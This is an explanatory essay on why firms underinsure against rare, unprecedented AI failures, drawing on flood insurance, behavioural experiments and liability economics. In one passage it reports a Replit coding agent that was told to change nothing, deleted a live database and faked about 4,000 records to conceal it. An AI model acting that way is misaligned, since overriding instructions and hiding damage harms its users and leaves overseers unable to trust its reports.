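# Why organizations underinsure against rare AI failures that have not happened yet

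## What it means to underinsure against an AI failure with no precedent

An organization underinsures against a risk when it holds less insurance, or takes fewer precautions, than a stated benchmark recommends. Researchers have mostly studied this in households. Many people turn down insurance against rare disasters, buy it soon after one strikes, and let it lapse after a few quiet years. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) also face a small chance each year of a very large loss. They may underinsure for the same reasons as homeowners or for different ones, or they may not underinsure at all.

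Much of the household evidence comes from the US National Flood Insurance Program. Congress set it up in 1968, partly because private insurers offered so little flood cover, according to Wharton's *The National Flood Insurance Program* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026) reports that the program is still the main source of flood insurance for American homes, with 4.55 million policies and over $1.3 trillion of cover. The law requires many owners in mapped high-risk areas to buy flood insurance. Only about 4% of American homeowners have it, though that is a share of all homeowners, including those on high ground.

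### Insurance, safeguards and whose loss it is

A firm with insurance pays a yearly premium, and the insurer covers some or all of the loss if a failure occurs. A firm can also spend on safeguards, which make a failure less likely or less harmful. Examples include tests before a model goes into use, a monitor that can halt it mid-task, and backups that let engineers restore a deleted database. An insured firm may take less care, which economists call moral hazard, and an insurer may refuse a firm that has no safeguards. But a firm can buy either without the other, so it may have too little insurance, too few safeguards, or both.

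Who suffers the loss also matters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) separates a firm's own losses, where an AI system damages its data, operations or reputation, from its liability, where the system harms a customer or a member of the public who then sues. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer. Some harm fits neither category because the victims cannot show which company caused their loss, or the company cannot pay. The victims then bear the loss themselves, and it never appears in the accounts of the firm or its insurer.

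Three kinds of organization are involved. Developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train advanced AI models. Deployers, such as a bank or a hospital chain, use those models in their own products or operations. Insurers sell cover to both and can misjudge a rare risk as easily as their customers can.

An AI failure with no precedent is a severe one with no comparable loss on record. Trout and colleagues explain that insurers call a low-probability loss "catastrophic" when it reaches roughly hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller accidents do have a record. In one case they describe, a coding agent at the software company Replit was told to change nothing, but it deleted a live database and faked about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. The same mechanism could plausibly cause a much larger loss elsewhere, but there is no history of such losses to count. *Dark Speculation*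 (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Any unprecedented failure that a firm could consciously decline to insure against belongs to the second group.

### Three benchmarks for "too little"

A hypothetical bank lets AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) move money between its customers' accounts. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agents go wrong across many accounts at once and cost the bank $500 million. The expected loss, the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, is $500,000 a year. A separate monitor that costs $200,000 a year would halve the probability. The bank does not buy the monitor, even though it would save $250,000 a year on average, $50,000 more than it costs.

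That is a mistake by the expected-loss benchmark, because a firm should buy any protection that lowers its average yearly cost by more than the price. The same benchmark gives a firm much less reason to buy insurance. An insurer has to pay its staff and earn a return on its capital, so it will normally charge more than $500,000 to cover this risk, and a firm that cares only about averages should then refuse. Such a firm could have no insurance at all and still not be underinsured in this sense.

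Expected utility changes the answer for a buyer who is risk-averse, meaning one for whom a very large loss hurts more than in proportion to its size. Instead of averaging dollars, the buyer averages the utility, or subjective value, of the wealth left in each outcome. A common choice is to let utility be the logarithm of wealth, which makes losing half of one's wealth about 69 times as bad as losing 1% of it. Suppose the firm owns $1 billion. The highest premium P that it should pay for full cover is the one that leaves it exactly as well off insured as uninsured. In millions of dollars:

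ln(1,000 − P) = 0.999 × ln(1,000) + 0.001 × ln(500)

The solution is about $693,000, well above the expected loss. For a firm with $100 billion, the same calculation gives about $501,000. So if an insurer charged $650,000, only the smaller firm should buy the policy, though both face the same risk. Whether a company should be risk-averse at all is a separate question. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats firms as typically risk-neutral, which makes expected loss the benchmark again.

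Greater risk aversion does not always mean that a buyer should spend more on prevention, because money spent on a safeguard such as a monitor is gone even if the safeguard fails, which makes the worst outcome slightly worse. In this case, greater risk aversion does justify spending more, and the $1 billion firm should be willing to pay up to about $346,000 for the monitor.

Damage to society is the widest benchmark, since it includes harm to people outside the firm. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which models how firms decide how much capable AI to deploy, gives the expected social damage from a security breach as (1 + e) × p × L, where p is the probability of a breach, L is the firm's own loss, and e is the harm to outsiders as a multiple of L.

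If the failure cost customers and other banks a further $500 million that they never recovered, e would be 1 and the expected damage $1 million a year. The monitor would then be worth $500,000 a year to society but still only $250,000 to a firm that counts its own average losses. At a price of $400,000, refusing the monitor would be in the firm's financial interest, even though society would gain from the purchase. Trout uses this kind of benchmark, under which care is efficient when one more dollar of precaution brings exactly one more dollar of social benefit.

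Whether an organization spends too little or too much on safety can depend on the benchmark. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model that supplies several competing firms. Competition generally drives those firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may spend less than would maximize either industry profit or overall welfare, because it does not collect the full value of its safety work.

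At $200,000 the monitor passes all three tests, so nobody can explain the firm's refusal by saying that it used a different benchmark.

| Benchmark | Most the monitor is worth per year | Lowest yearly probability at which a $200,000 monitor pays |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $250,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Expected utility (firm with $1 billion, logarithmic utility) | about $346,000 | about 1 in 1,730 |
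| Cost to society (outsiders lose another $500 million) | $500,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

### When nobody knows the probability

This calculation assumes the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, but nobody can supply that figure for a failure with no precedent. The last column of the table shows how little room there is for error. If the true chance were 1 in 2,000, the monitor would save only $125,000 a year, and the firm would be right, judging by expected loss, to go without the monitor.

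It takes a long time to learn from experience how likely such a failure is. If a hundred firms each ran such agents for a year without a disaster, that record would, by the usual 95% standard, rule out only yearly probabilities above about 3%. At 3%, the expected loss is $15 million a year. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years of operation without a disaster, added up across firms. These calculations assume that firms fail independently and that their systems stay the same, and neither assumption looks safe. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, and that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. Firms running the same model can fail for the same reason, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent trials would, and last year's record comes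 from weaker systems than those in use now.

An assessor can respond by picking a cautious number or a lenient one. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes using the upper bound of a probability to deliberately overstate the risk, or the lower bound to understate it and spare firms needless requirements. For the hundred quiet firms, the upper bound would justify spending up to $7.5 million a year on something that halves the risk. A lower bound near zero would justify spending almost nothing, so the amount depends almost entirely on the assessor's attitude to uncertainty.

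Expert judgment is the usual substitute for data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats it as crucial where no history exists and recommends updating it as evidence arrives, but warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that, for the most advanced AI, how to use such estimates properly and where their limits lie remain underexplored. Insurers have no better estimates of their own. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply six tests of insurability to AI, one of which is whether anyone can assess the probability and severity of a loss.

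Expected utility has the same difficulty because it also needs a probability. A firm that thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 in 500 or practically zero should, on the standard theory, act as if it were 1 in 1,000. The theory makes no adjustment for the firm's uncertainty about the probability. The result is also very sensitive to the size of the loss. If the loss rises from $500 million to $900 million, the $1 billion firm's highest acceptable premium rises from $693,000 to about $2.3 million. The social benchmark needs the same inputs plus an estimate of harm to outsiders, which may mean tracing consequences far from the system that caused them.

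The economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot say how likely each one is. Carpenter and colleagues argue that advanced AI poses a deeper problem because nobody can complete the list. They propose writing detailed scenarios and having insurance underwriters put numbers on them, citing terrorism insurance as a precedent. A 2024 federal data request asked American insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The exercise shows that insurers can estimate the size of a loss that has never occurred. Estimating how likely the bomb is would be a separate and harder task, and the firm with the $500 million exposure needs to know both the size and the likelihood of its potential loss.

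Waiting for better evidence also carries risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which early action may entrench measures that do not work and delay may leave society exposed. A firm deciding on a monitor faces much the same dilemma. We can say only that the firm is spending too little by the expected-loss benchmark if the yearly chance of failure is at least 1 in 1,250.

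### The gap in cover and four explanations for it

Trout writes that "the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI". He thinks existing policies probably cover most of the small losses seen so far. They are less likely to cover large losses, because standard policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also cap what the insurer pays for any single error. With a $5 million cap, the insurer would pay a total of $5 million for fifty lawsuits over one mistake, which is 1% of the invented firm's loss.

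Trout's employer sells AI insurance and could gain from the compulsory cover he recommends, though he states that the company did not fund the research. He bases his conclusion on the usual terms of policies, not on a count of the cover that firms hold. Those terms are easy to check, so the conflict of interest seems a bigger worry for his recommendation than for his conclusion. A company can also be uninsured without being underinsured. One with $100 billion and no AI cover might have exactly the right amount under the expected-loss benchmark.

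The firm might not buy the $200,000 monitor for several reasons. Its managers may treat a chance of 1 in 1,000 as if it were zero. Or they may understand the risk but lack the incentive to act, because much of the loss would fall on customers, on taxpayers or, if the firm went bankrupt, on victims it could not pay. Adequate cover is also hard to buy, and some policies now exclude AI altogether, so there may be no underwriter to ask why the monitor is missing. Finally, the firm may not be underinsured at all. On this view, large firms, with specialist staff and deep reserves, do not make the household's mistake, and an outsider who sees a shortfall may have the probability wrong or may have overlooked some cheaper protection already in place.

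## The view that people treat very small risks as zero

Threshold neglect means treating any probability below some cutoff as zero. If the bank's managers have a cutoff of 1 in 500, they will ignore the 1 in 1,000 chance that their AI agents go wrong, and buy neither the $200,000 monitor nor insurance.

Managers who treat the risk as zero would turn the monitor down even at $20,000, and even if the possible loss were $5 billion. If they were merely optimistic and underestimated the chance, they would buy it at a low enough price.

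A cutoff can also lead to overspending. If the true chance were 1 in 500, the monitor would halve it to 1 in 1,000, which the managers would round down to zero. They would think they had removed an expected loss of $1 million a year, and would pay up to that much for a monitor that saves only $500,000. Consumers also seem to pay extra to eliminate a risk entirely. Kunreuther and Pauly (2001), in *Ignoring Disaster*, cite a survey by Viscusi and Magat about an insect spray that caused 30 poisonings for every 10,000 bottles sold. Respondents would pay about $2 more per bottle to halve the risk and $8 more to remove it, though removing it would be worth only $4 if value were proportional to the reduction in risk.

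### Evidence from homeowners and urns

Howard Kunreuther, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, led the field survey behind much of this research. His team interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas across the United States and 1,006 in 18 earthquake-prone areas of California, and published the full results in 1978. About half of the homeowners had insurance, which let the team compare them with the uninsured. *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) summarizes the findings. Many homeowners didn't know insurance was available or misunderstood its terms, and many had little idea how likely a disaster was or how much damage it would do. Even those with firm views about the expected loss and the premium often made decisions that expected utility theory would not predict. A surprisingly large number of the uninsured expected no federal aid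 after a disaster, so the prospect of aid does not explain why they lacked insurance.

The survey is better evidence of ignorance than of a cutoff, because people who have never heard of flood insurance have not weighed a small probability and dismissed it. Researchers needed laboratory experiments to find out what people do when they know the odds.

In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), the psychologist Paul Slovic and four colleagues described experiments in which subjects imagined drawing from six urns of red and blue balls. In one urn, 1 ball in 1,000 was blue, and a subject who drew it lost 1,000 points. In another, 250 balls in 1,000 were blue, and a subject who drew one lost only 4 points. Each urn had an expected loss of one point, and the insurance premium was also one point. A risk-averse player should insure against all six losses, and should want the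 policy against the 1,000-point loss most. Subjects instead bought more insurance against the likelier, smaller losses.

Subjects showed the same pattern when real money was at stake. The researchers also built a computer game in which subjects managed a farm for five hours and received a salary that depended on their results. In each year of the game, subjects chose crops, fertilizer and insurance against natural hazards. Kunreuther and Slovic report that subjects in all the experiments tended to reject insurance against unlikely but large losses.

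Slovic and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that people treat risks below some cutoff as zero. The second is that each extra point lost hurts less than the one before, so losing 1,000 points feels less than 1,000 times as bad as losing one. People who felt this way would find the policy against the rarest loss the worst value. But they would also rather gamble than pay a sure premium, so they should refuse all six policies at this price. The second explanation therefore doesn't account for the subjects who insured against the small losses. A cutoff combined with some risk aversion fits them better.

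Many subjects said they were disinclined to worry about unlikely hazards. Kunreuther and Slovic attributed this to a "finite reservoir of concern", since people who worried about every remote threat could do little else. But subjects also viewed insurance as an investment, and a policy that often pays out looks like a better investment than one that probably never will. Someone who thinks this way may know that the rare loss could happen and still not insure against it.

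Another experiment gives clearer evidence of a cutoff, at least in some people. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), whose work Kunreuther and Pauly discuss, had subjects bid real money for insurance against losing $4. Average bids stayed close to the expected loss except at the lowest probability, 1 in 100, where some subjects bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The researchers then raised the loss to $40, and a similar split lasted through 50 rounds. When bids split this way, almost nobody bids close to the average. If banks divided in the same way, total spending on monitors could look about right while many banks had none.

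### How well the urn result has held up

Later experiments gave conflicting results. Theil argues in *To Insure or not to Insure* (2000) that the original pattern came from how the researchers posed the problem. Hershey and Schoemaker (1980) stated losses in money instead of points, and their results contrasted sharply with those of the urn experiments. Loubergé and Outreville (1994) asked students the same questions in two formats. Students who saw the questions one at a time, in mixed order, preferred to insure against the rare, large losses. When students saw them together, in order, 40% to 60% bought insurance at every level of risk.

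Theil kept the ordered group but dropped the urns and stated each probability as an average number of losses per thousand. His subjects, 118 students in Vienna, preferred to insure against the rare, large losses. The table shows their choices when the premium equaled the expected loss.

| Chance of loss | Loss in the urn game (points) | Loss in Theil's version (money) | Theil's students preferring insurance |
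|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 1 in 200 | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

More than 70% of the students declined a fairly priced policy against the most common loss, and about 40% declined one against the rarest. Many of them may have disliked paying for insurance, so the refusals against the rarest loss don't necessarily show that students neglected the risk.

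Theil then pooled 491 subjects from his own study and two earlier ones. Their choices varied with the format of the probabilities and of the losses, and he concluded that the preference for insuring against small, likely losses was an artefact of the experimental design. The pooled data cannot support so strong a conclusion, because only the subjects of Slovic and colleagues played for points and only Theil's saw losses per thousand. Anything else peculiar to either study would produce the same correlation as its format. Still, there is reason to distrust the urn results, because Slovic and colleagues told subjects to aim for the fewest negative points. Going without insurance gives the best possible score 999 times in 1,000 with the rarest loss, but only three times in four with the most common one.

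Susan Laury, Melayne McInnes and Todd Swarthout (2009), whose work Trout cites, ran a stricter test. Nearly all their subjects first earned $60 in a quiz and then risked losing some or all of it. Each subject decided whether to insure against each of 18 gambles, knowing that only one, drawn at random, would count. The researchers kept the expected loss and the insurer's markup constant and varied only the probability and size of the loss, so less likely losses were larger. Subjects bought more insurance against the less likely losses. The researchers concluded that if people underinsure against catastrophes outside the laboratory, something other than the low probability must be contributing.

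This is the strongest evidence against the urn result because subjects could lose money, so the complaint that nothing was at stake doesn't apply. It is weaker evidence about the bank, because nobody could lose more than $60 and the experimenter had just described the risk, so no subject could overlook it.

A hurricane experiment with 1,346 people in Florida also found little neglect among people who knew the odds. In *Insuring against catastrophic risks*, Kunreuther, Botzen and colleagues (2018) describe a ten-period game in which each player owned an imaginary $100,000 house and faced a 1 in 25 chance per period of $50,000 in damage. Only 6% went uninsured in all ten periods. In *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, a working paper on what appears to be the same experiment, Kunreuther and Pauly count 63% of participants as behaving consistently with expected utility. But 1 in 25 is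 forty times the bank's risk, so someone who treats risks below 1 in 500 as zero would have behaved normally in this game.

Actual purchases give the original result some support. Browne, Knoller and Richter, in *Behavioral bias and the demand for bicycle and flood insurance* (2015), used the records of an insurer that sold both kinds of cover as additions to a home policy. Many more customers bought cover for bicycle theft than for floods. It helps that both kinds of cover came from the same insurer, but someone who lives on a hill and cycles to work has good reason to choose the bicycle cover. The researchers found the rest of their evidence mixed.

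People in general do not seem to prefer insuring against likely losses over rare ones when they know the odds and have money at stake. But the split bids suggest that some people do place no value on protection against a rare loss.

### When looking costs too much

A rational buyer might also ignore a rare risk. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, assume that people maximize expected utility but must spend money or effort to discover the true probability of a loss. In the model in their 2001 draft, a risk-averse buyer has wealth W and could lose L. The buyer must spend S to learn the probability of the loss, p, and the premium per dollar of cover, z. Insurers know p and charge z = p(1 + λ), where λ is their markup for costs and profit.

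The buyer can ignore insurance altogether, buy at once from the first insurer at whatever it charges, or pay S to learn p and z before deciding. To value the choice of ignoring insurance, the buyer considers each value that p might have, gives it a weight v for how likely it seems, and averages the results:

EU(ignore) = Σ v(pⱼ) × [pⱼ U(W − L) + (1 − pⱼ) U(W)]

Here U stands for utility. To value a search, the buyer considers each pair of probability and premium that the search might reveal, with a weight w for how likely that pair seems. For each pair, the buyer works out the best amount of cover, I\*, which may be zero:

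EU(search) = Σ w(pⱼ, zₖ) × [pⱼ U(W − S − L + I\* − zₖI\*) + (1 − pⱼ) U(W − S − zₖI\*)]

Searching makes sense only if it has higher expected utility than both ignoring insurance and buying at once. The buyer pays S in every case but gains only if the search finds a policy worth having. For a rare loss, that gain may be small even when the loss would be enormous.

The firm with $1 billion and logarithmic utility would pay up to about $693,000 a year for full cover against the $500 million loss, so a policy priced at $650,000 leaves it only $43,000 better off. Even if its managers expect an inquiry to end in a purchase, they do better not to investigate if establishing the probability and comparing policies costs $60,000 every year. The inquiry would pay for itself if its findings stayed valid for two years, but AI systems are changing so quickly that the findings may not last that long.

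An insurer's price can save the buyer some of this work. If an insurer charges $650,000 for $500 million of cover, or 0.13 cents per dollar, and expects to cover its claims, it must believe that the yearly chance of the loss is no higher than about 1 in 770. A risk-averse buyer who trusts competition to keep markups low can skip the search and buy. A firm that cannot get a quote for its AI risks cannot use the price in this way.

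Kunreuther and Pauly concede that most people do not reason like this. They suggest that many buyers expect to be the unlucky ones who pay too much, and that hard selling makes these buyers more suspicious because it suggests the agent earns a high commission. People also show little interest in probabilities. In an experiment by Huber and colleagues (1997) on risky managerial decisions, only 22% of subjects asked for any information about probabilities.

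### A cutoff in the mind

When McClelland and colleagues told subjects the probability of a loss, some still bid nothing for insurance. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an experiment with very small probabilities and large sums at stake, in which many people would pay nothing for insurance even when they knew the exact probability. The burden of finding out the probability cannot explain those refusals. Kunreuther and Pauly do count worry as well as money in that burden, but this makes their model hard to distinguish from one in which people treat risks below some threshold as zero.

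A trusted public estimate of AI risks would help a firm that finds research too expensive, but it might do nothing for managers who read "1 in 1,000" and think "never". Kunreuther and Pauly describe a study in which people judged the safety of a fictional chemical plant in New Jersey. Even when the researchers gave them the risk of dying in a car accident for comparison, people could not distinguish a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10 million.

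Prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, does not settle whether people treat very small risks as zero. In the theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight rather than its probability, and they give small probabilities too much weight. Under the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to choices about losses in 1992, a 1 in 1,000 chance gets a weight of 1/119. A bank that used this weight and valued every dollar equally would pay up to $4.2 million a year for full cover.

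So in its usual form the theory implies too much insurance. In *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) show that existing formulas of this kind would lead people to insure fully against any loss that is rare enough, even if premiums were unfair and buying insurance carried fixed costs. They point out that this contradicts the evidence. *Rediscovering Risk* says that near zero "all bets are off". Trout notes that people seem either to round very small probabilities down to zero or to exaggerate them greatly, perhaps because they sort chances into crude categories such as "it certainly won't happen" and "it may happen". This describes the two groups of bidders well enough, but it doesn't show which group a particular bank's managers would join.

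Emotion seems to have a lot to do with whether people treat a very small risk as zero. *Low-probability insurance decisions* (Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas, 2002) found that how concerned people felt, rather than how likely they thought the loss was, distinguished those who ignored the risk from those who paid far too much for insurance.

Robinson and Botzen came closest to measuring the cutoff in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern* (2018). They asked 1,041 Dutch homeowners to imagine buying a €240,000 house in a flood-prone area and to state the most they would pay for insurance against €60,000 in damage at each of nine probabilities. A person's cutoff was the lowest probability at which they would pay anything. People who worried more about flooding, or who expected to regret being uninsured if a flood came, had lower cutoffs. But Kunreuther and colleagues report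 that worry and regret did not affect the maximum amounts people would pay.

That pattern fits a two-step decision, in which people first decide whether a risk deserves attention and only then consider what protection is worth. The purchases in the study were hypothetical. The study also cannot show that worry lowers the cutoff, because people who already take small risks seriously may worry more.

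### When nobody can state the odds

Most of these experimenters told their subjects the probability of a loss. AI developers have no such figure, and it is unclear whether this makes them more or less likely to neglect the risk.

Schade and colleagues tested this by giving some subjects exact probabilities and others ambiguous ones. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay anything, and the rest offered more. This suggests that threshold neglect should be less common for AI risks than for risks with known odds, because a manager with no agreed probability cannot easily say that the risk falls below a cutoff. A year without failures at a hundred firms rules out only probabilities above about 3%. With a cutoff of 1 in 500, the manager would have to pick an estimate near the bottom of the remaining range before rounding it down to zero.

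The same experiment gives little reason to expect that those who do pay will spend the right amount. Multiplying the ambiguous probability by 1,000 hardly changed the sums that people offered. If managers behave similarly, a better estimate of the chance that AI agents go wrong may barely change their spending on safeguards.

Laboratory subjects also have someone to describe the loss and ask what protection would be worth, which most firms lack. Kunreuther's homeowners had to raise the question themselves, and many had apparently never done so. A deployer that has never had an AI disaster seems closer to the homeowners than to the laboratory subjects. Its own record may also lead it to underestimate the risk. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) found that people who sampled outcomes for themselves, instead of reading the odds, gave rare events too little weight.

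Listing risks separately can make them easier to ignore. Suppose a developer's risk register contains five kinds of severe AI failure, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000. A manager with a cutoff of 1 in 500 who reads the list line by line will ignore all five, although the chance that at least one happens in a year is about 1 in 400. Kunreuther and Pauly make the same point about homeowners, who might ignore floods and earthquakes separately but pay attention to the combined chance of losing the house. The length of time a firm considers also matters. Over three years, the bank's 1 in 1,000 chance grows to about 1 in 334, which is above its managers' cutoff.

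### Whether AI founders are especially prone to it

Trout argues that biases about catastrophic risk are "very prevalent in the frontier AI industry". He notes that the industry is young and, as of 2025, had not had a major accident to learn from. Many of its companies are startups, whose founders tend to be optimistic, overconfident and unusually willing to take risks. Young companies also tend to rely more on intuition than on formal risk management. He adds that overconfident and optimistic people buy too little insurance, which is one of his reasons for thinking that AI companies will not buy enough unless the law requires it.

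Trout's evidence about founders comes from two reviews of research on entrepreneurs in general, by Åstebro and colleagues (2014) and by Kerr, Kerr and Xu (2018). These are a reasonable starting point because many AI companies are startups, but he cites no study that asked AI founders how likely they thought a catastrophe was or what they would pay to prevent one. Founders of companies that train advanced models may differ from other entrepreneurs, and these companies soon employ many other people. Trout also counts Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta among the industry's older players. It is unclear whether companies of that size correct their managers' biases, and he acknowledges that most research on these biases either studies consumers or does not distinguish consumers from firms.

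The traits he lists also differ from threshold neglect. An overconfident founder may accept that AI disasters are possible but believe that only careless competitors will have them. A founder who likes risk may estimate the chance correctly and take it anyway. Developers have also begun to write guidelines for managing catastrophic risks, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the chance was zero. Trout says it is unclear how much of that work is "simply good PR". The guidelines are evidence against neglect if they lead to real spending on safeguards, but if they are mostly publicity, they are weak evidence of what managers believe.

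One of Trout's arguments doesn't assume that founders are biased. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value, which economists call the winner's curse. Trout thinks something similar happens in AI development. Suppose ten developers each estimate the same risk honestly, some too high and others too low. The developer with the lowest estimate has the least reason to slow down, so the leading company is likely to be one that underestimated the danger. It would soon correct its estimate if accidents were frequent, but not if a disaster happened once in a thousand years of operation. This seems to me the most persuasive part of his case, though it explains why a company would underestimate a risk, not why it would treat the risk as zero.

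Trout also attributes founders' willingness to take risks partly to venture capital. Venture investors back many startups and need only a few enormous successes, so they reward founders who pursue rapid growth at high risk. A founder who responds to that pressure may know the odds of a disaster and still see no reason to buy the monitor.

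## The view that incentives, not misjudgment, explain the shortfall

Economists who study accidents would explain the shortfall by pointing out that a firm counts only the part of a loss it expects to bear. A company could therefore forecast disasters perfectly and still spend far less on preventing them than the harm to society would justify.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Suppose the bank would owe the $500 million to its customers but has only $100 million in assets. After a disaster it would pay $100 million and go bankrupt, and its customers would lose the other $400 million. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, because a court cannot collect money the firm does not have.

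Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out how this weakens the incentive to take care. Let x be the amount spent on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss. Society wants the level of care that minimizes the combined cost of precautions and accidents:

x + p(x) × L

A risk-neutral firm with assets A can never pay more than A, so it minimizes a smaller sum:

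x + p(x) × min(L, A)

The monitor lowers p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. That is worth $250,000 a year to a bank with at least $500 million in assets, but only $50,000 to the bank with $100 million, which therefore refuses to pay $200,000 for it. A bank would need $400 million to break even.

Firms with few assets may take no care. Suppose banks could buy any amount of monitoring, and every $200,000 halved the chance of failure. The best amount for society would be about $159,000 a year. A bank with $400 million in assets would spend about $94,000, and any bank with less than about $289 million would spend nothing.

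The legal rule also affects a firm's incentive to take care. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a bank that bought the monitor would owe nothing even if its agents went wrong. Shavell shows that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive than strict liability does. The table applies both rules to the bank, assuming that courts treat buying the monitor as reasonable care.

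| Bank's assets | Yearly value of the monitor under strict liability | Yearly value under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| $300 million | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| $500 million or more | $250,000 | $500,000 |

If the monitor costs $200,000, the bank with $300 million buys it only under negligence, and the bank with $100 million never buys it. Courts may not know what reasonable care is for a technology this new, which would make the negligence rule less useful.

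Trout discusses a complication that the economist Randolph Beard raised in 1990. If a firm goes bankrupt, the money it spent on safety would have gone to the victims anyway, so safety is slightly cheaper for a firm that might not survive. For rare disasters the discount is tiny, about $100 a year on the $200,000 monitor.

Limited assets also remove much of the reason to insure. Full cover would cost $500,000 a year at a fair price, and four-fifths of that premium would cover customer losses that a bank with $100 million in assets could not pay itself. Shavell finds that a risk-neutral firm in this position buys no liability insurance. A risk-averse firm buys full cover if its assets exceed a critical level and none if they fall short. If the firm's utility is the square root of its wealth, the critical level for this risk is about $250 million.

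The same protection from loss can encourage firms to take on dangerous projects. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

### What owners lose in a bankruptcy

Shavell's formula leaves out future profits, which owners lose along with the firm's current assets when it goes bankrupt. Trout describes a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that includes this loss. In that model, the fear of insolvency can make a firm either more or less careful.

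If the owners of the $100 million bank expect future profits worth $400 million today, a disaster would cost them $500 million, and the monitor is again worth $250,000 a year to them. If those profits are worth $900 million, the monitor is worth $500,000 a year, which is more than the harm to customers would justify. But a firm can also fail because it makes too little money, and spending on safety makes that more likely. If paying for the monitor raised the yearly chance of running out of money by 1 in 10,000, it would cost the owners with $500 million at stake an average of $50,000 a year and cancel their entire gain.

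Evans and Gilpatric find that when lawsuits are the main threat to a firm's survival, it may take more care than a firm with unlimited funds. When poor profits are the main threat, it takes even less care than limited assets alone would imply. Trout thinks many AI startups fear falling behind their competitors more than they fear a lawsuit over a rare disaster. They run at a loss, so their wish to survive probably makes them less careful about catastrophes.

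Evidence from polluters suggests that financial trouble reduces care. In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) followed about 350 American firms that eventually declared bankruptcy. As bankruptcy approached, their rate of releasing pollutants above permitted limits rose by 50%. After they filed, compliance returned to its earlier level. Limited assets alone would not explain that recovery, since a firm that has just filed has very little left to lose. The pressure to survive seems a better explanation, because it eases once creditors have to wait.

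Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that firms had more spills when their current or earlier cash flow was low. Spills were unrelated to later cash flow, so they probably didn't cause the money troubles. In two natural experiments, spills also rose after firms' finances suffered a shock and fell after they improved. This evidence concerns harms that happen often enough to count. It makes it plausible that an AI developer short of cash would cut spending on catastrophic risk, and that nobody would notice the cut for years, but it doesn't measure whether this happens.

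### Whether the largest developers could pay

Trout argued in earlier papers that judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay the damages it owes, was the main distortion in the AI industry. He now thinks otherwise, a conclusion he writes "came as a surprise". He asked which developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, using their finances as of mid-2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets and a market value above $1 trillion. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic lacked the cash but might have raised it if the disaster had not scared off their investors.

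Trout also asks whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk would run OpenAI and xAI very differently if the companies had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident. His gut feeling is that they would not, even at $80 billion, and he concludes that other distortions matter at least as much. He doesn't estimate the size of any of these distortions, so the ranking is his judgment.

The argument also depends heavily on the $20 billion figure. Trout chose it because it is about the most that insurers could cover for a single company. That makes sense in a study of insurance, but it is not an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost. US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so $20 billion corresponds to 2,000 deaths. Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million Americans, a loss of $13 trillion by the same measure, and AI developers themselves acknowledge that biological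 harms are possible.

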